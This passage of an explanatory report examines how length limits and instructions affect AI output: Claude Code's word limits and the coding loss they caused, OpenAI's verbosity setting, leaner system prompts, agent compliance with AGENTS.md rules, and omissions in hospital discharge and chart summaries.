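| With the other change | 80 | 77 |

Testing the length line alone would show no harm. Removing either change from the full prompt recovers 3 points, so adding the two ablation results together would suggest a loss of 6 points, when the total loss is only 3. An interaction like this might explain why the early tests missed the problem, or those tests may simply have lacked tasks that the line made harder.

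The line also contained two limits, and both were removed together, so the result doesn't show which one caused the harm. The 25-word limit is more likely the cause, because it had no exception and applied while the model was still working. A coding agent can use the text between tool calls to note what it has found and what to try next. If the model does some of its reasoning in that text, limiting it could harm the code, much as answer-only prompts harmed accuracy on open-ended questions. Anthropic reports no test of this.

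The size of the loss is uncertain too. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, state whether the 3% is relative or in percentage points, or report how much the scores vary between identical runs. When many lines are tested on many evaluations, a few scores will fall by chance. Chance is less likely to explain a drop in both models, but more runs would be better evidence.

The account describes harm to coding quality but not whether the 100-word responses left out warnings that users needed. Still, it suggests that a limit on the length of an agent's messages can affect the agent's other work, and that weeks of testing can miss the effect. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to this system prompt, and to release riskier changes gradually.

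### OpenAI's verbosity setting

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) illustrates the company's verbosity setting with the question "Why is the sky blue?" The answers are roughly 90 words long at low, 95 at medium and 250 at high. All three explain why air scatters blue light, why the sky isn't violet and why sunsets are red. The longest adds haze, polarised light and the sky on Mars. The low setting removes only extras here, but this is a single example that OpenAI chose, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

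An explicit instruction overrides the setting. If a user asks for a five-paragraph essay, GPT-5 should write five paragraphs at every level, though their length may vary.

In early tests, developers at the code editor Cursor found GPT-5's status messages too long and its code too terse, with single-letter variable names. The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications* reports that they set verbosity to low for everything and added a prompt instruction to use high verbosity when writing code. The messages became shorter and the code easier to read.

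This is the developers' own impression, and they give no figures. Their approach makes sense because readers want different things from status messages and code. But Claude Code's word limits didn't apply to code either, and coding quality still fell. A developer who shortens an agent's messages would need to test the code as well.

OpenAI cautioned that a later model, GPT-5.1, could be so concise that its answers were incomplete, and suggested stressing completeness in the prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* similarly warns about broad instructions such as "Be concise", because the model already tends to write less than GPT-5.5. The guide recommends listing what a short answer must keep, such as required facts, caveats and next steps, and what to cut first, such as introductions and repetition. Cahyono's more successful remedy also had the model identify the essential points before shortening,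 but OpenAI reports no test of its own wording.

For very tight limits, an OpenAI help page suggests telling the model to reply "Need more room" if 100 tokens are not enough. If the model complies, the user learns that the limit was too tight. Most of the incomplete answers in Cahyono's experiment contained no such warning.

It is unclear whether the setting works with GPT-6 models. The help page restricts it to GPT-5 models, and OpenAI's guide to the GPT-6 family doesn't mention it. But the guide says GPT-6 supports the existing capabilities of GPT-5.6, so the setting may still work. To control style, the guide recommends putting instructions in the prompt. It also warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in files it reads, and advises developers to check those files. An old brevity rule in one of them could unintentionally shorten answers.

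### Shorter system prompts

By July 2026, Anthropic had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for its newest models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team member Thariq Shihipar said that the old prompt had constrained the models too much. The new one has fewer examples and prohibitions, and more background information.

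Wu said that some of the old rules were right only about 90% of the time. One required the model to always verify changes to a program's interface, which is unnecessary if the user only wants to reword a label. The team replaced it with an explanation of when running the program is useful. Older models still get the full prompt.

Neither mentioned the word limits from April, but the 25-word limit seems to have been this kind of rule, since it would suit most messages and be too tight for some. The change also affects plans, because "always verify" is a step in a plan. Removing that step makes sense for a model that can judge when to check its work, but it would be riskier for a model like GPT-5 mini, which resolved far fewer issues when its plan left out validation.

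The interview contains no scores for the shorter prompt, and Wu said that the team doesn't have complete confidence that a given change improves the output. On a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and used 41% to 66% fewer tokens, though OpenAI advises developers to treat these ranges as a rough guide. Its advice on leaner prompts covers repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions together, so the figures don't show what removing a plan or a length limit would do.

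### Instruction files in 268 repositories

Developers also give coding agents standing rules in files such as AGENTS.md, which the agent loads at the start of a session. The 2026 study *Do They Do as They Are Told?* checked such rules against 6,541 commits, which are saved sets of changes, made by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex in 268 repositories. The work had three steps:

1. A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions from 621 versions of the files. Of these, it classed 6,552 as explicit, concrete and possible to check from the changed files.
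2. Another model wrote ten checking programs for each instruction, along with ten pairs of invented commits to test them on. The researchers accepted a program if it passed at least two of these tests and another program largely agreed with it. This gave them programs for 4,123 instructions.
3. They ran each program on the commits that touched a relevant type of file. Only 2,053 instructions had any such commits.

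Average compliance was 59.8%, but very few rules were close to the average. The agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every commit checked, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some.

Part of this split arises because many rules had few relevant commits. The median rule had three, and about a quarter of the rules had only one, which can only produce a score of 0% or 100%. But if agents had a 60% chance of following every rule in each commit, independently of the others, only about 28% of rules with three commits and 9% of rules with five would score 0% or 100%. In the study, 86.2% of rules with at least five commits did, so small numbers of commits can't explain most of the split.

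Faulty checking programs may explain more of it, because a faulty program can give the same wrong verdict every time. When one of the researchers reviewed 94 programs, only 67 (71.3%) checked the rule correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. If a file illustrates a naming rule with one file name, the program might fail every commit that doesn't contain that name. Other programs passed any commit in which they found no violation, even if the rule didn't apply to it. The programs also examined whole files instead of just the agent's changes, so someone else's old mistake could count against an agent repeatedly.

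A commit can also match a rule by chance, or because the agent would have done the same thing anyway. If a file asks for a naming style that the existing code already uses, an agent will probably copy that style whether or not it has read the rule. The study has no comparison without the rules, so the 59.8% measures how often the work agreed with the rules, not how much the rules changed it. An experiment could remove one rule at a time and count how many commits still matched it.

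Steps in a procedure are especially hard to check this way. For example, if an agent is told to run the linter, a program that looks for common mistakes in code, the finished files don't show whether it did. The study therefore offers little evidence on the kind of plan that Liu and colleagues varied. Among the rules the researchers could check, average compliance was lower for rules about testing (49.2%) than for rules about how to write the code (63.6%), and the difference remained when they left out the rules with the least evidence.

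Copilot's commits matched 66.0% of its rules on average, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. The agents worked in different projects with different rules, so these figures aren't a fair ranking.

Following the rules doesn't guarantee better work either. The study cites an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which files written by developers slightly raised the success rate of coding agents, while files written by models slightly lowered it. The files also raised costs by about 20%. But the study also cites work by Lulla and colleagues that associated an AGENTS.md file with 16.6% lower token use, so the effect on cost is unsettled.

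### Discharge summaries in a Dutch hospital

Hospitals have compared generated summaries with those written by professionals, which few of the controlled experiments did. A discharge summary tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital and what should follow. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 physician-written summaries with GPT-4o's summaries of the same hospital stays. The patients left an academic hospital in Groningen during one week in April 2025. The hospital used GPT-4o through a tool made by Epic, which sells medical records software.

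Two clinicians rated each pair from 1 to 5 on three measures without knowing which summary was which. The scores in the table are medians.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 124 words | 204 words |
| Shortest and longest | 68 and 176 words | 40 and 966 words |
| Completeness | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total out of 15 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
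| Trusted by both raters | 85.3% | 95.5% |

Mehri and colleagues emphasise that the total scores did not differ, but the total gives conciseness the same weight as completeness. A doctor can skip an unnecessary sentence but may not notice that a change of medication is missing. Both raters distrusted nine of the generated summaries and none of the physicians'. Some of that distrust may have been a reaction to GPT-4o's style, which the raters might have recognised.

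Twenty of the generated summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these omitted the course of the illness or treatment, and nine omitted the plan for the patient's care.

The study doesn't show whether the prompt included a length limit that could explain these gaps. Epic keeps the exact prompt secret, and the published description covers the audience, the structure and the omission of routine details, but no word limit. There was a hard limit of 4,096 tokens, which would be about 3,000 words in English. Even if Dutch takes more tokens per word, this limit can't have shortened the summaries, since the longest was 176 words. The narrow range of lengths could come from an undisclosed instruction or from GPT-4o's default behavior.

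Even if the word limit were known, it would not explain why GPT-4o's summaries differed from the physicians', because the physicians may have known the patients and GPT-4o had only the records. Only a controlled test of summary length could show what a limit removes.

The clinicians rated the summaries without seeing the patients' full records, so they could easily have missed a plausible invention or a fact that both summaries left out. They reported no inventions, but that is only weak evidence that there were none. The researchers also excluded six cases in which the tool failed to produce a summary. In ordinary use, physicians at the hospital have to review and edit the generated text, so the scores don't describe the summaries that other doctors receive.

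### Chart summaries in a US health system

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of another Epic tool, which summarises notes from a patient's earlier visits. Ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried the tool in August and September 2024. It used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which is now a very old model. The physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries, and two reviewers sorted the comments by subject.

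| Subject of the comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Accurate or relevant content | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Technical limits, such as too few tokens | 27 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Too long | 6 |
| Invented or wrong information | 5 |

Missing information came up about nine times as often as invention or error, and confusing information four times as often. The tool also included things the physicians didn't need. One summary omitted a patient's tests for a kidney transplant, although they were in a note the tool had summarised. Another listed a patient's bunions and chickenpox when the colonoscopy was what mattered. A longer summary might have included the transplant tests, but so might one of the same length with better-chosen content. Kahl and colleagues suspect that the single prompt contributed to the omissions, because emergency physicians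 and family doctors look for different things.

The study reports no length instruction in that prompt. The tool did have a limit of 8,192 tokens, but this covered the notes and the summary together. One physician complained that the tool could read only two notes as a result. This limit probably caused omissions by keeping some of the notes from the model, but the study doesn't show that the summaries had too little room.

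The physicians chose what to comment on, and a gap is harder to notice than a false statement, so the counts are not error rates. Kahl and colleagues cite a check of 450 clinical notes that found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invention rate of 1.47%. Omissions were also more common in that check, but by a much smaller margin than in the comments.

In one of the five comments on invented or wrong information, a physician reported that a summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate when the note called it severe. That error could do more harm than many missing details, because it could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.
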